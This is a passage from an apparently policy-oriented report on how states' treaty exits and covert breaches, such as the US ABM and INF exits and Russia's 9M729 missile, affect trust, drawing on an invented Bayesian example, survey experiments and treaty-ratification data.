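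Brewster illustrates this with the Bush administration's treatment of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators considered a violation of the Geneva Conventions. If other governments blamed the administration, a new president with different views could restore the country's reputation fairly easily. If they blamed the voters for accepting such policies, recovery would take several elections. If they thought the American constitution gives any president too much freedom in wartime, the damage might last until the constitution changed or presidents had behaved differently for a long time.

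The American exits can be read in more than one of these ways. They seem to reflect one party and its advisers, since Republican presidents made both decisions, John Bolton played a part in each, and President Clinton, a Democrat, had tried to keep the ABM Treaty by amending it. They can also be read as evidence about the presidency itself. Neither president needed a vote in Congress to leave, and according to Helfer most lawyers think a president can lawfully withdraw from a treaty alone. Every later president will inherit that power, so a partner that trusts the current one still has to consider who might be in office ten years later.

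Russia's record is harder to separate from its government. Blandford observes that in countries such as Russia and China the real decision-makers have stayed much the same for long periods, so a change of government gives other states less reason to forget past conduct. Putin led Russia as president or prime minister throughout the 9M729's flight tests and deployment. The Krasnoyarsk case is more encouraging because Gorbachev did not choose the site and his government admitted the violation, though it took about four years to do so.

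More broadly, Brewster complains that theorists can use reputation to explain almost anything. If a state complies, they can say it was protecting its reputation, and if it does not, they can say something else mattered more. In *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009), Brewster says this makes their claims "invariably correct". One partial remedy is to decide in advance how much each kind of conduct should count, and why.

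### An illustrative calculation

Suppose there are three kinds of state. A keeper almost always stays in its treaties and observes them. A leaver observes a treaty while it is bound but withdraws when the treaty becomes inconvenient. A cheater tends to stay and break the rules in secret. A partner does not know which kind it is dealing with, so it starts by giving each a probability of one in three. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

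Suppose a partner initially thinks a state is equally likely to be a keeper, a leaver or a cheater. Suppose also that the chance of openly leaving a given treaty within ten years is 5% for a keeper, 50% for a leaver and 10% for a cheater. If the state leaves, the partner can apply Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence. Because the three kinds were equally likely at the start, this only requires dividing each kind's chance of leaving by the sum of the three, 65%. The probability that the state is a leaver is then about 77%, compared with 15% for a cheater and 8% for a keeper.

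Now suppose that a cheater has a 60% chance of secretly breaking a treaty within ten years and that others detect half of these breaches, so the chance of finding a cheater in breach is 30%. Suppose also that the chance of such a finding is 1% for a keeper and 2% for a leaver, to allow for mistakes and false accusations. The three chances add up to 33%, so the probability that a state found in breach is a cheater is 30 out of 33, or about 91%.

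If ten years pass without a finding, the probability that the state is a cheater falls only from 33% to 26%. The drop is small because seven in ten cheaters would also go ten years without a finding, either because they did not cheat in that time or because nobody noticed.

The table gives these results together with two variations explained further on.

| What the partner sees | Keeper | Leaver | Cheater |
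|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| An open exit | 8% | 77% | 15% |
| An open exit after the other side's breach | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A breach that someone finds | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| A breach found in a treaty with no lawful exit | 2% | 33% | 65% |
| Ten years with no breach found | 37% | 37% | 26% |

An open exit lowers the probability that the state is a cheater from 33% to 15%, because cheaters seldom leave openly. This result quantifies Helfer's argument. The exit also lowers the probability that the state is a keeper, from 33% to 8%. It should therefore mildly reassure a partner that mainly fears deception, but worry one that needs the agreement to last.

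The results depend on the starting probabilities. If the partner thinks cheaters are rare and starts with 60% for a keeper, 35% for a leaver and 5% for a cheater, a discovered breach raises the probability of a cheater to about 54%. That is much less than 91%, but still more than ten times the starting 5%.

A change of government would weaken any of these conclusions. If there is an even chance that the new government behaves like its predecessor or that the partner must return to its starting estimate of one in three, the probability that the state is a leaver falls from 77% to about 55%. The partner has no such reason to revise its estimate if the leader has not changed.

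### What a simple count leaves out

The United States had to announce its treaty exits for them to have legal effect, so they are all on record. Russia's breaches are on record only if someone found them. A list of exits and known breaches therefore leaves out undetected breaches, which makes secretive states look better than they are.

The same invented numbers show how large this error can be. Over ten years, a historian would record about 50 exits and two breaches among 100 leavers, and about 10 exits and 30 breaches among 100 cheaters. Anyone who counted exits and breaches equally would find 52 bad marks for the leavers and 40 for the cheaters, and would conclude that the cheaters were more reliable, even though they had committed 60 breaches, half of them unseen.

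Staying in a treaty doesn't prove good faith either. Suppose that ten years pass with no exit and no discovered breach, and that the two events are independent for each kind of state. The probability that the state is a keeper rises to about 46%, mostly because it is now less likely to be a leaver. The probability that it is a cheater falls only from 33% to 31%. Russia was in this position in the early years of the 9M729 missile, when it remained in the INF Treaty and the United States had not yet recognized a violation.

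A clean record should reassure a partner more when others were more likely to detect a breach, and very little when nobody could verify compliance. If others caught nine cheats in ten instead of half, ten years without a finding would reduce the probability that the state is a cheater to about 19%. If they caught only one in ten, the probability would be about 32%, close to its starting value.

The same problem affects the cases of the radar and the missile. American intelligence found both before they were ready for use, but this does not show that serious violations are found in time, because the comparison cannot include violations that nobody found, whichever country committed them.

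### Cheating when the state could have left

Cheating reveals more about a state's reliability when the state could have left the treaty lawfully. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a government that can no longer accept the limits must obey, renegotiate or break them, and some governments that would have left openly will cheat instead. Helfer, writing about treaty design, describes an easy exit as a safety valve for states that might otherwise become habitual violators.

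In the example, suppose that having no exit raises a leaver's chance of a discovered breach from 2% to 15% and leaves the other chances unchanged. A state found in breach then has about a 65% chance of being a cheater, compared with 91% if it could have left. The chance that it is a leaver that felt trapped rises from 6% to 33%. A partner could reasonably offer such a state another agreement, this time with a withdrawal clause.

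The Soviet Union and Russia cannot use this excuse, because Article XV of both the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty allowed withdrawal. Russian officials discussed leaving the INF Treaty for years before the United States discovered the 9M729 missile. Under that treaty, the United States was also giving up missiles in return for Russia's restraint. Leaving was arguably not a real alternative for Russia, because it would have freed the United States to build similar missiles and Moscow would have taken the blame. But a state that cheats to keep its partner's restraint wants the benefits of the agreement without its burdens, and that is what a future partner most needs to know.

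### When the exit answers a breach

The calculation for an open exit assumed that the other side was complying. If the other side has cheated, keepers also have a good reason to leave, so an exit is weaker evidence that a state is a leaver. Guzman's theory is consistent with this, since an exit that everyone expected gives other governments little new information.

Suppose that after a partner's breach the chance of leaving rises to 30% for a keeper, 60% for a leaver and 30% for a cheater. After an exit, the probability that the state is a leaver is 50% instead of 77%, and the probability that it is a keeper is 25% instead of 8%. If all three kinds were equally likely to leave, each probability would stay at one in three after an exit.

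The original numbers apply to the ABM exit, because the United States did not accuse Russia of a violation when it left. The INF exit falls somewhere between the two sets, since Russia's breach was probably not the only American motive. If the chances of leaving are halfway between the two sets, the probability that the United States is a leaver is about 59%. A partner that thought Russia's breach was only a pretext should put it closer to 77%, and one that believed the United States would have stayed if Russia had destroyed its missiles should put it closer to 50%.

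## How do other governments and publics react to exits and breaches?

The United Nations' public register of treaties contains evidence of how governments have reacted to hundreds of real treaty exits. In *Damaged Relations*, the political scientist Averell Schmidt used the register to measure how a state's partners behave after it leaves a treaty. No similar record exists for secret breaches, so much of the evidence about violations comes from surveys in which people react to hypothetical ones.

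### Fewer treaties with the state that left

Schmidt collected every recorded entry into and exit from 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. States joined these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew 1,430 times. Many withdrawals were coordinated, for example when all the members replaced an old treaty with a new one, but in 572 cases a state left while others remained bound. One exit makes further exits more likely, so Schmidt focused on the first exit from each treaty, which gave him 222 cases.

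He measured a state's cooperation with the leaver by counting, for each year, the treaties the state ratified that the leaver had already joined. For instance, Canada ratified four treaties in 1975 that the United States had already joined, so its score towards the United States for that year is four.

Ratifications rise and fall for many reasons, so simply comparing the years before and after an exit could mislead. Schmidt therefore matched each remaining member of the treaty with up to five non-members that had resembled it over the previous four years. He matched them on trade with the leaver, military and economic power, level of democracy, and how many treaties each state had been joining alongside the leaver. He then subtracted the change among the non-members from the change among the members.

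By this measure, members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties alongside the leaver over the seven years that began with the exit. The gap was 5.3% one year after the exit and 9.8% four years after. An average treaty had about 25 members. At their earlier pace, they would have made about 368 such ratifications in seven years, but after an exit they made about 29 fewer. Non-members showed no significant change.

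The loss is modest, at less than a tenth of the ratifications the leaver could have expected. It does not seem to come from relations that had already soured, since Schmidt found no drop before the true exit date when he reran the analysis with each exit dated two years earlier. The leavers also did not cause the loss by avoiding their former partners. They joined fewer treaties in general after leaving, but the fall was no steeper for treaties that those partners belonged to.

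### Damaged relations or a bad reputation?

Schmidt concludes that the harm from a withdrawal comes from direct experience. The other members shared an obligation with the state that left, then had to defend the treaty and bear the consequences, while non-members only read about the exit. Withdrawals are public, so if an exit showed everyone that a state was unreliable, non-members would have become more cautious too.

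This explanation also fits the larger drop after exits that attracted more attention, such as those by major powers or from the founding charters of international organisations. The drop was also larger for treaties with many members. This counts against the idea that non-members had not heard about the exits, since news of an exit from a small treaty should spread least.

France's withdrawal in March 1966 from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces shows how an exit can damage relations. President Charles de Gaulle had signalled for years that he wanted to leave, and President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid recriminations "no matter what the temptation", but they were still angry. When de Gaulle told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that American troops must leave France, Rusk asked whether that included the dead in military cemeteries. American officials then pressed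 West Germany to offer terms for keeping French troops on German soil that the Americans expected France to reject. Outside the alliance, the Soviet ambassador said Moscow would gladly sign a treaty with France, and *The Japan Times* covered the crisis for two months without quoting a Japanese official on it.

But Japan had little reason to comment, and Moscow welcomed a split in NATO whether or not it trusted France. The wider data have the same problem. A government that joins a treaty with fifty members depends little on the reliability of any one of them, so non-members could have distrusted the leaver and still ratified as before.

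Members may also have learned more from the exit than non-members did. Schmidt accepts that the matching cannot capture how much each state valued the treaty. When a state leaves a fisheries treaty, for example, a neighbour that depends on fishing learns much more from the exit than one that does not fish. If members did learn more, the exit would still have affected the leaver's reputation, though narrowly. The study gives good evidence that exits cool relations with the partners left behind, and weaker evidence that everyone else trusts the leaver as much as before.

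### What the treaty data leave out

Almost all of these 222 exits were lawful, and the departing state ignored the treaty's notice terms in only two. Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees, and China gave no notice instead of six months when it left the International Rice Commission. The results therefore show that a lawful exit can still cause resentment, but they cannot show how much worse an unlawful exit would be.

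The register omits covert violations. It lists a state that cheats in secret, or stops complying without announcing it, as a member in good standing. Schmidt expects that including such cases would make the average reaction harsher, which is plausible but untested.

Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. Schmidt grouped them with the 121 exits from economic treaties because both kinds directly harm the treaty partners, so the combined result mostly reflects economic exits.

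Schmidt also left out two-party treaties like the ABM and INF Treaties, so his results do not easily extend to them. The register often does not show which side ended such a treaty, and if the two countries cooperate less afterwards, either could be responsible. For treaties with fewer than 19 members, he found no significant effect on later ratifications, so it would be risky to apply the 7.9% figure to an AI agreement between two or three powers.

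An exit ends a treaty that has only two parties, whereas larger groups usually survive one. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds, using withdrawals between 1815 and 2014, that a single departure generally does not end an international organisation, although the risk grows as more members leave. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia lost the whole treaty but was also freed from its own obligations, while the members in Schmidt's data remained bound after their partner left.

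### Does distrust spread to other subjects?

A survey experiment in October and November 2016 tested whether violating one agreement makes people doubt that a state will keep a different one. The 1,098 American participants were asked to imagine that South Korea had signed a security treaty with the United States and promised not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some read that an independent organisation had found South Korea violating the treaty in its treatment of captured North Korean agents. Others read that South Korea had kept its promise. Both groups then judged how likely South Korea was to keep a new agreement protecting historical artefacts in wartime. Reading about the violation lowered participants' confidence by 23.3 percentage points.

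Other participants also read about the violation but considered a different new agreement. Americans were least confident that South Korea would keep a second treaty on prisoners. They were 4.7 points more confident about the agreement on artefacts, and another 10 points more confident about one on trade tariffs.

A parallel survey asked 1,000 South Koreans what they thought Americans would believe. They expected Americans to be more trusting about artefacts than about prisoners, but no more trusting about tariffs than about artefacts. If officials share this view, they will overestimate how widely a breach would hurt their country.

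The differences between topics are less certain than the first result, because only the agreement on artefacts had a comparison group that read about compliance. Americans might trust South Korea more on tariffs than on prisoners even if it had never broken a treaty. But many respondents wrote that they saw the topics as separate. South Korea is also an American ally, and respondents were not told whether it had tried to hide the violation.

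Schmidt's data show a similar pattern for exits. After a state left an economic or security treaty, its former partners also ratified fewer human rights and environmental treaties with it. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties had a weaker effect on shared ratification of economic and security treaties, and part of that decline may have begun before the exit. The effects across subjects were smaller when Schmidt excluded treaties that covered both groups of subjects.

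Distrust therefore seems to spread to other subjects, but in a weaker form. That supports Downs and Jones's idea that a state has several reputations, provided these are understood to affect each other. It also suggests that partners would give the American and Russian records on missiles more weight in an agreement on military AI than in a trade deal.

### The same weapons, with and without a broken promise

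Blandford argues that a breach makes a state look more dangerous than the weapons alone would. This is hard to test on real cases because the weapons and the breach usually arrive together. In a May 2024 experiment that separated them, 1,515 American adults were asked to imagine that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also learned that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment, China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint.

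The broken promise lowered China's score by 0.40 points and Japan's by only 0.16 on a four-point scale of how likely people were to believe the country's future commitments. The share who thought they would probably believe the country fell by 18 percentage points for China and by 5 for Japan, and the drop for Japan was too small to rule out chance.

The build-up was the same in each case, so the broken promise itself reduced trust, as Blandford's argument predicts. But the promises were broad political statements with no notice period or inspections, so breaking them is only loosely comparable to violating the INF Treaty. The loss of trust also did not make people significantly less willing to work with either government.

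Americans punished a rival more than twice as heavily as Japan, an ally, for much the same conduct, which matters for anyone who treats reactions as evidence of reliability. Japan's record might justify some of that leniency, but an ally's build-up also threatens Americans less. Russians would presumably be similarly hard on an American exit.

### Denials and excuses

A government that gets caught can still influence how others react. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) asked roughly 2,800 Americans to imagine an unnamed country accused of invading its neighbour or imprisoning its political opponents. The government declined to comment, denied the facts, called the law obsolete, or admitted the act and pleaded special circumstances, such as a terrorist threat. Some participants then read a rebuttal by a United Nations expert body. All participants rated their support for punishments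 such as economic sanctions.

Denial made people less certain that the government was guilty and reduced support for punishment by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Pleading special circumstances reduced support for punishment by nearly twice as much, leaving people just as certain about the facts but less outraged. Attacking the law itself had no clear effect.

The United Nations rebuttal removed all the benefit of denial but only part of the benefit of an excuse. A smaller survey of 285 officials, mostly American, showed a similar pattern. Morse and Pratt recruited them by messaging about 22,000 people on LinkedIn, so these officials may not be typical.

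No international body had inspected the 9M729 missile, so the United States had to contradict Russia's denials alone. In the experiment, an impartial finding was enough to overcome a denial, which suggests that Russia benefited from the lack of such a finding.

An exit under a supreme-interests clause resembles the more successful excuse, because the leaving state admits what it is doing and points to extraordinary events. If people respond to exits as they did to the violations in the experiment, an open exit with believable reasons should provoke less punishment than a denied breach that an international body has confirmed. This is only an analogy, because every government in the experiment was accused of breaking the law.

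### Has anyone compared an exit with a breach?

*The Accommodation Dilemma* (Walter 2023) comes closest to studying lawful and unlawful conduct together. It covers three kinds of uncooperative behaviour. Britain, which was lawfully leaving the European Union, and Switzerland wanted access to the EU market with exemptions from its rules. Russia had invaded Ukraine. Turkey was blocking Finland and Sweden from joining NATO, and the EU was withholding money from Hungary to force judicial reforms.

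In each case Walter asked people in the affected countries how firmly their side should respond. The surveys about Britain and Switzerland each had more than 10,000 participants across the EU. Before answering, some participants read that giving in would encourage more such behaviour, some read how standing firm would harm them, and the rest read both or neither.

The warning about encouraging others generally produced a firmer stance than the warning about costs. On Britain and Switzerland, people who read both warnings became firmer still, perhaps because they thought a costly refusal would be more convincing. Finns and Swedes who read any of the messages about Russia were somewhat less keen on tighter sanctions than those who read none, and the message about energy prices and recession had the largest effect. In Hungary, that message raised support for tighter sanctions across the whole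 sample and lowered it only among people who saw Russia as the main aggressor. In Sweden, none of Walter's messages about Turkey made a significant difference.

These results show that a country's response depends partly on how much it would hurt that country, which is unrelated to the other state's reliability. They do not show whether people judge exit less harshly than breach, because Walter asked different populations about Britain and Russia, and the questions concerned exemptions from market rules in Britain's case and wartime sanctions in Russia's.

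No published study seems to compare a lawful exit directly with a covert breach of the same treaty, and the existing figures are not comparable. The 7.9% fall in Schmidt's data counts ratifications by governments, while the 23.3-point fall in the Korean experiment measures individuals' opinions about an invented case, so the larger number does not prove that breaches do more harm. A simple experiment could compare the two directly. One group would read that a state left the treaty after giving six months' notice and then built a missile the treaty bans, and another would read that the state built the same missile in secret while still a member. Both groups would then estimate the chance that the state would keep a new agreement.

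### Anger is a poor forecast

Even that experiment would measure only what people expect. A state's partners may react strongly to an exit or breach because they are angry, have lost something or want to deter others, even if they don't expect the state to do it again.

Schmidt's results suggest that governments react to a withdrawal for reasons beyond predicting the next one. Former partners ratified fewer treaties with a state that had left one, and the drop was about the same whether or not that state changed its leader in the following six years. If partners were only trying to predict another exit, a change of leader would usually matter to them. France was an exception. Its allies began joining more treaties alongside it around the time of de Gaulle's death in 1970 and were back at the old rate by 1972. Some of them had believed all along that they could wait him out.

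Morse and Pratt found something similar among individuals. Half of their participants read that the accused country had usually obeyed international law, and half read that it had often violated international law. This record affected support for punishment less than a plea of special circumstances did, although past behaviour seems the better guide to future behaviour. People may reasonably base punishment on the act itself rather than on what it predicts, but then we can infer little from the punishment about the risk of another violation.

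Reactions inside the leaving state may be more informative, because they affect what its later governments can do. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports four experiments from Donald Trump's first term, in which Republicans tended to support leaving such organisations and Democrats tended to oppose it. Describing an exit as good for American interests won over some independents. A president whose voters approve of leaving has less to fear from doing it again, even if it annoys other governments.

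Leaving a treaty may also change what those voters think of it. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* reports evidence from the United States and Argentina that signals of withdrawal weakened public support for the Paris Agreement, especially among the leader's supporters. An exit could therefore make the next one politically easier at home, even if foreign partners had forgiven the first.

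## Do states that left or cheated once do the same again?

Both Washington and Moscow have repeated their earlier behaviour. After leaving the ABM Treaty, the United States left the INF Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal, the Open Skies Treaty and, twice, the Paris climate agreement. Moscow had already run a secret biological weapons programme and built the Krasnoyarsk radar before it hid the 9M729 missile. But one president made most of the American exits, and since 2007 Moscow has also abandoned several agreements openly, which would be unexpected if it simply preferred to cheat.

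The table lists these acts and three cases from other countries. "Notice" is the time between a state's formal announcement and the date it took effect.

| State and agreement | What it did | Notice | Was it complying? | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, ABM Treaty | Left (notice December 2001) | 6 months | Yes | Signed new arms treaties in 2002 and 2010 |
| US, Iran nuclear deal | Left, May 2018 | None | Yes, until it left | Restored sanctions |
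| US, INF Treaty | Left (notice February 2019) | 6 months, but suspended at once | Very probably | Tested a formerly banned missile |
| US, Paris Agreement | Left (notice November 2019) | 1 year | No known breach | Rejoined in February 2021 |
| US, Open Skies | Left (notice May 2020) | 6 months | Yes, by its own account | Stayed out under Biden |
| US, Paris Agreement | Left again (notice January 2025) | 1 year | No known breach | Gave notice to the UN climate convention |
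| US, 66 international bodies | Ordered withdrawal, January 2026 | 1 year for the climate convention; varied elsewhere | Varied | Still in the climate convention until February 2027 |
| US, New START | Let it expire, February 2026 | None needed | Kept the limits but withheld data | Called for a broader treaty |
| Moscow, Biological Weapons Convention | Kept a secret programme after joining in 1975 | None | No | Admitted it in 1992; the US says it continues |
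| Moscow, ABM Treaty | Built the Krasnoyarsk radar | None | No | Admitted the breach in 1989 and dismantled it |
| Moscow, conventional forces treaty | Suspended, December 2007 | 150 days | Disputed | Left in November 2023 |
| Moscow, INF Treaty | Tested the 9M729 from 2008 | None | Very probably not | Deployed it in 2016 |
| Moscow, Open Skies | Left (notice June 2021) | 6 months | Disputed | Suspended New START |
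| Moscow, New START | Suspended, February 2023 | None | No, according to the US | Stayed near the warhead limit |
| Moscow, nuclear test ban | Revoked ratification, November 2023 | None needed | Treaty not in force | Said it would not test first |
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | Left (notice December 1934) | 2 years | Mostly | Built larger battleships |
| North Korea, NPT | Announced exit, January 2003 | 1 day | No | Tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 |
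| Five European states, landmine ban | Left (notice June to August 2025) | 6 months | No known breach | Prepared to acquire mines |

### American exits after the ABM Treaty

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It was a political commitment, not a treaty, so it had no withdrawal clause. Trump withdrew the United States from it on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran had also met some of its hardest obligations early, shipping out most of its enriched uranium and disabling a reactor core.

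The US exit from the Iran nuclear deal should worry a future partner more than its exit from the ABM Treaty. Iran was complying, had already given up things it could not quickly recover, and got no notice period. The deal's defenders think the United States broke its word. A critic could answer that Iran knew the risk, because 47 Republican senators had warned its leaders in March 2015 that the next president could revoke the deal. The warning makes the exit less surprising, but it is also a reason for future partners to think they may not be able to rely much on an American president's signature without the Senate's approval.

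The United States then tried to keep one of the deal's benefits. In August 2020, two years after announcing that it no longer participated, it claimed a participant's right to restore United Nations sanctions on Iran. Almost every other member of the Security Council rejected the claim.

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, in steps that it announced. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* also dates the growth of Iran's stocks to the period after the American exit. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) reports that, by October 2024, inspectors estimated that Iran had 182 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The deal had limited enrichment to less than 4 percent. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of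 Pennsylvania, the United States and Israel have since tried to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme, but have not yet succeeded.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. In May 2020 the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw. As with the INF Treaty, it cited a Russian breach, in this case limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. But these restrictions were visible and fairly narrow, and many European members, which faced the same restrictions, wanted the United States to stay. Joe Biden criticized the withdrawal as a candidate, but as president he decided not to rejoin.

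Biden reversed the first US exit from the Paris Agreement, under which countries set and report their own targets for cutting greenhouse gases. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, Trump's government gave notice on 4 November 2019, the exit took effect a year later, and the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside. Trump left again after returning to office. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the formal notification to the other members, records notice on 27 January 2025 and an exit on 27 January 2026.

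The Paris Agreement lets a member leave for any reason after its first three years, so neither American exit required a breach by another member or an extraordinary event. Countries are not legally bound to meet their targets, so the immediate effect of leaving was on policy. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports a United Nations finding that the United States had abandoned the emissions pledge it made barely a year earlier, in 2024 under Biden.

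On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 more bodies, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), gives the general reason that membership was contrary to American interests. Counting these withdrawals as 66 broken relationships would be an exaggeration, because the list includes a forum of European road laboratories and several UN offices. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ceasing to take part or pay, as far as the law permits.

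The most important withdrawal is from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty that underlies the Paris Agreement. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), and will leave a year later. Zelinsky (2026), in *The Cost of US Withdrawal From 66 International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, argues that returning would take a new two-thirds vote in the Senate. If so, this exit will be much harder to reverse than the first exit from Paris, which Biden undid without a Senate vote on his first day in office.

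### How New START ended

New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, is the main exception to the American pattern. The United States never withdrew from it, even though the treaty had a supreme-interests clause and Russia suspended it in 2023. Instead, the United States responded by withholding data and missile-test measurements and no longer facilitating Russian inspections. The U.S. Department of State calls these steps countermeasures, which are temporary breaks from a state's obligations that the law allows in response to another state's breach. The department said that the United States still observed the limits on warheads and launchers in 2024 and would reverse the countermeasures if Russia complied.

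New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which Biden and Putin agreed to in 2021. It therefore expired on 5 February 2026, without either country having withdrawn. Liang (2026) describes its last months in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, he said he wanted a new and better one.

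A senior official said the Trump administration rejected the limits because they left too much of Russia's arsenal unrestricted and did not cover China's, according to The Washington Times (2026). Trump had also complained about China when he left the INF Treaty. Letting a treaty expire differs from withdrawing, since it breaks no promise and uses no exit clause, but a partner could have predicted the decision from Trump's earlier complaint.

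Russia said in February that it would respect the limits as long as the United States did, but no negotiations followed for months. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject. In late September, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported the Kremlin's complaint about the delay. A Russian state outlet's article, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but this was a statement of intent that limits no weapons.

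### Moscow's hidden programmes and open suspensions

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing or possessing germ weapons. The Soviet Union joined in 1975 and secretly kept a large weapons programme, although the convention allowed it to leave on three months' notice. The United States first raised the breach in its compliance reports to Congress in January 1984, and President Boris Yeltsin confirmed the programme in April 1992. The convention has no inspectors, and a laboratory is far easier to hide than a ten-storey radar.

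Whether the programme ended after Yeltsin's admission is still disputed. The U.S. Department of State believes that Russia absorbed the programme instead of dismantling it and still maintains one. It cites construction at a military virology institute near Moscow, closed facilities, incomplete declarations and a law against disclosing information about the Soviet work. Russia denies having such a programme. The published evidence raises suspicion but is not conclusive, because defensive research needs similar laboratories. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials who made the same finding around 2005 accepted that much of the Russian research had legitimate defensive uses. The Soviet breach is certain, but the allegation against Russia rests largely on American intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

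Russia treated the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe differently. The treaty limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other non-nuclear weapons. Russia openly suspended it in December 2007, although the treaty allowed withdrawal but not suspension. Ryan writes that Russia listed six "exceptional circumstances" and said its president could quickly restore the treaty if the other parties met Russia's demands. Russia also kept its seat on the treaty's consultative body until 2015.

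Russia never resumed participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It left on 7 November 2023 after giving the required 150 days' notice, and the United States suspended its own obligations a month later. The United States argued that Russia's exit and its invasion of Ukraine had fundamentally changed the circumstances. Russia had made the same argument when it suspended New START, but the United States, unlike Russia, had not caused the change it cited.

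Russia's suspension of the conventional forces treaty lasted until it withdrew, and its suspension of New START lasted until that treaty expired. The United States and Russia also both suspended the INF Treaty before it collapsed. A state that suspends an arms treaty can legally return to it, but neither country did so in these cases. A partner should probably plan for a suspension to become permanent, whatever the suspending state promises.

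New START is also the best evidence that a state with a record of cheating can keep a treaty. In 2020, after Russia had deployed the 9M729, American officials found both countries in full compliance with New START, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty allowed frequent inspections and regular exchanges of data. Russia stopped allowing inspections in August 2022, and the United States found it in violation the following January, weeks before Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation.

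Russia promised to keep to New START's numerical limits afterwards. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the United States judged Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number. The U.S. Department of State's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) says that Washington could not certify Russia's compliance because it lacked Russian data. Even so, these estimates suggest that there was no large build-up.

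Two other Russian decisions followed American conduct. In June 2021 Russia gave notice that it was leaving Open Skies. The American exit had left Russia open to flights by America's allies but without the right to fly over the United States. In November 2023 Putin revoked Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force. He said he was matching the United States, which signed the treaty but never ratified it. Ryan notes that revoking ratification has generally been legally acceptable and that Russia, still a signatory, keeps its access to the treaty's worldwide monitoring data.

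The test-ban decision is weak evidence of whether Russia keeps binding promises. American officials make the more serious accusation that Russia secretly carried out small nuclear explosions after 1996 and failed to give the notification that an older treaty required. If they are right, Russia secretly broke a testing rule long before it openly loosened its commitment. They have not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge.

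### North Korea, Japan and the landmine ban

North Korea both violated the NPT and left it. It first announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended it one day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. The U.S. Department of State finds that North Korea was already violating the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons and its duty to accept inspections. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate.

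The timing of North Korea's exit makes it look like an attempt to escape the consequences of a discovered breach. North Korea went on to test its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and its sixth in 2017, and the United States says it has failed to keep promises it made in 1994, 2005 and 2018. An exit can be the last stage of a covert violation, so a state's compliance before it gives notice is at least as important as the notice itself.

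Japan gave far more warning when it left the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers. It gave notice on 29 December 1934, which ended the treaty for every party two years later. Japan had mostly complied, though both it and Italy concealed that some of their heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship in history, and hid the ship's true size, but this broke no treaty because the limits had expired.

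Japan's two years' notice that it was leaving the naval treaty gave Britain and the United States time to plan larger fleets, but it did not signal peaceful intentions. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 despite a treaty renouncing war, and in 1933 it announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. An observer in 1934 would have learned more about Japan from the invasion than from its proper use of a withdrawal clause.

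Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave six months' notice between June and August 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines. All five had destroyed their stockpiles, and none was accused of hiding mines. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined the convention. They had good reason to fear an invasion, since Russia was fighting a war of conquest in Ukraine.

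Lithuania had already left the convention on cluster munitions in March 2025, so it was leaving its second weapons treaty in a year. Before that, none of the five countries had a reputation for leaving treaties. Their geography and Russia's conduct were therefore much better grounds for predicting the withdrawals than their earlier exit records, which gave almost no warning.

Ukraine, also a party to the mine ban convention, could not leave in this way because a state at war that gives notice of withdrawal stays bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, which the text does not provide for. This supports Helfer's argument that an exit clause works as a safety valve, since a state that faces invasion and cannot leave may stop complying anyway.

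### Do leavers leave again?

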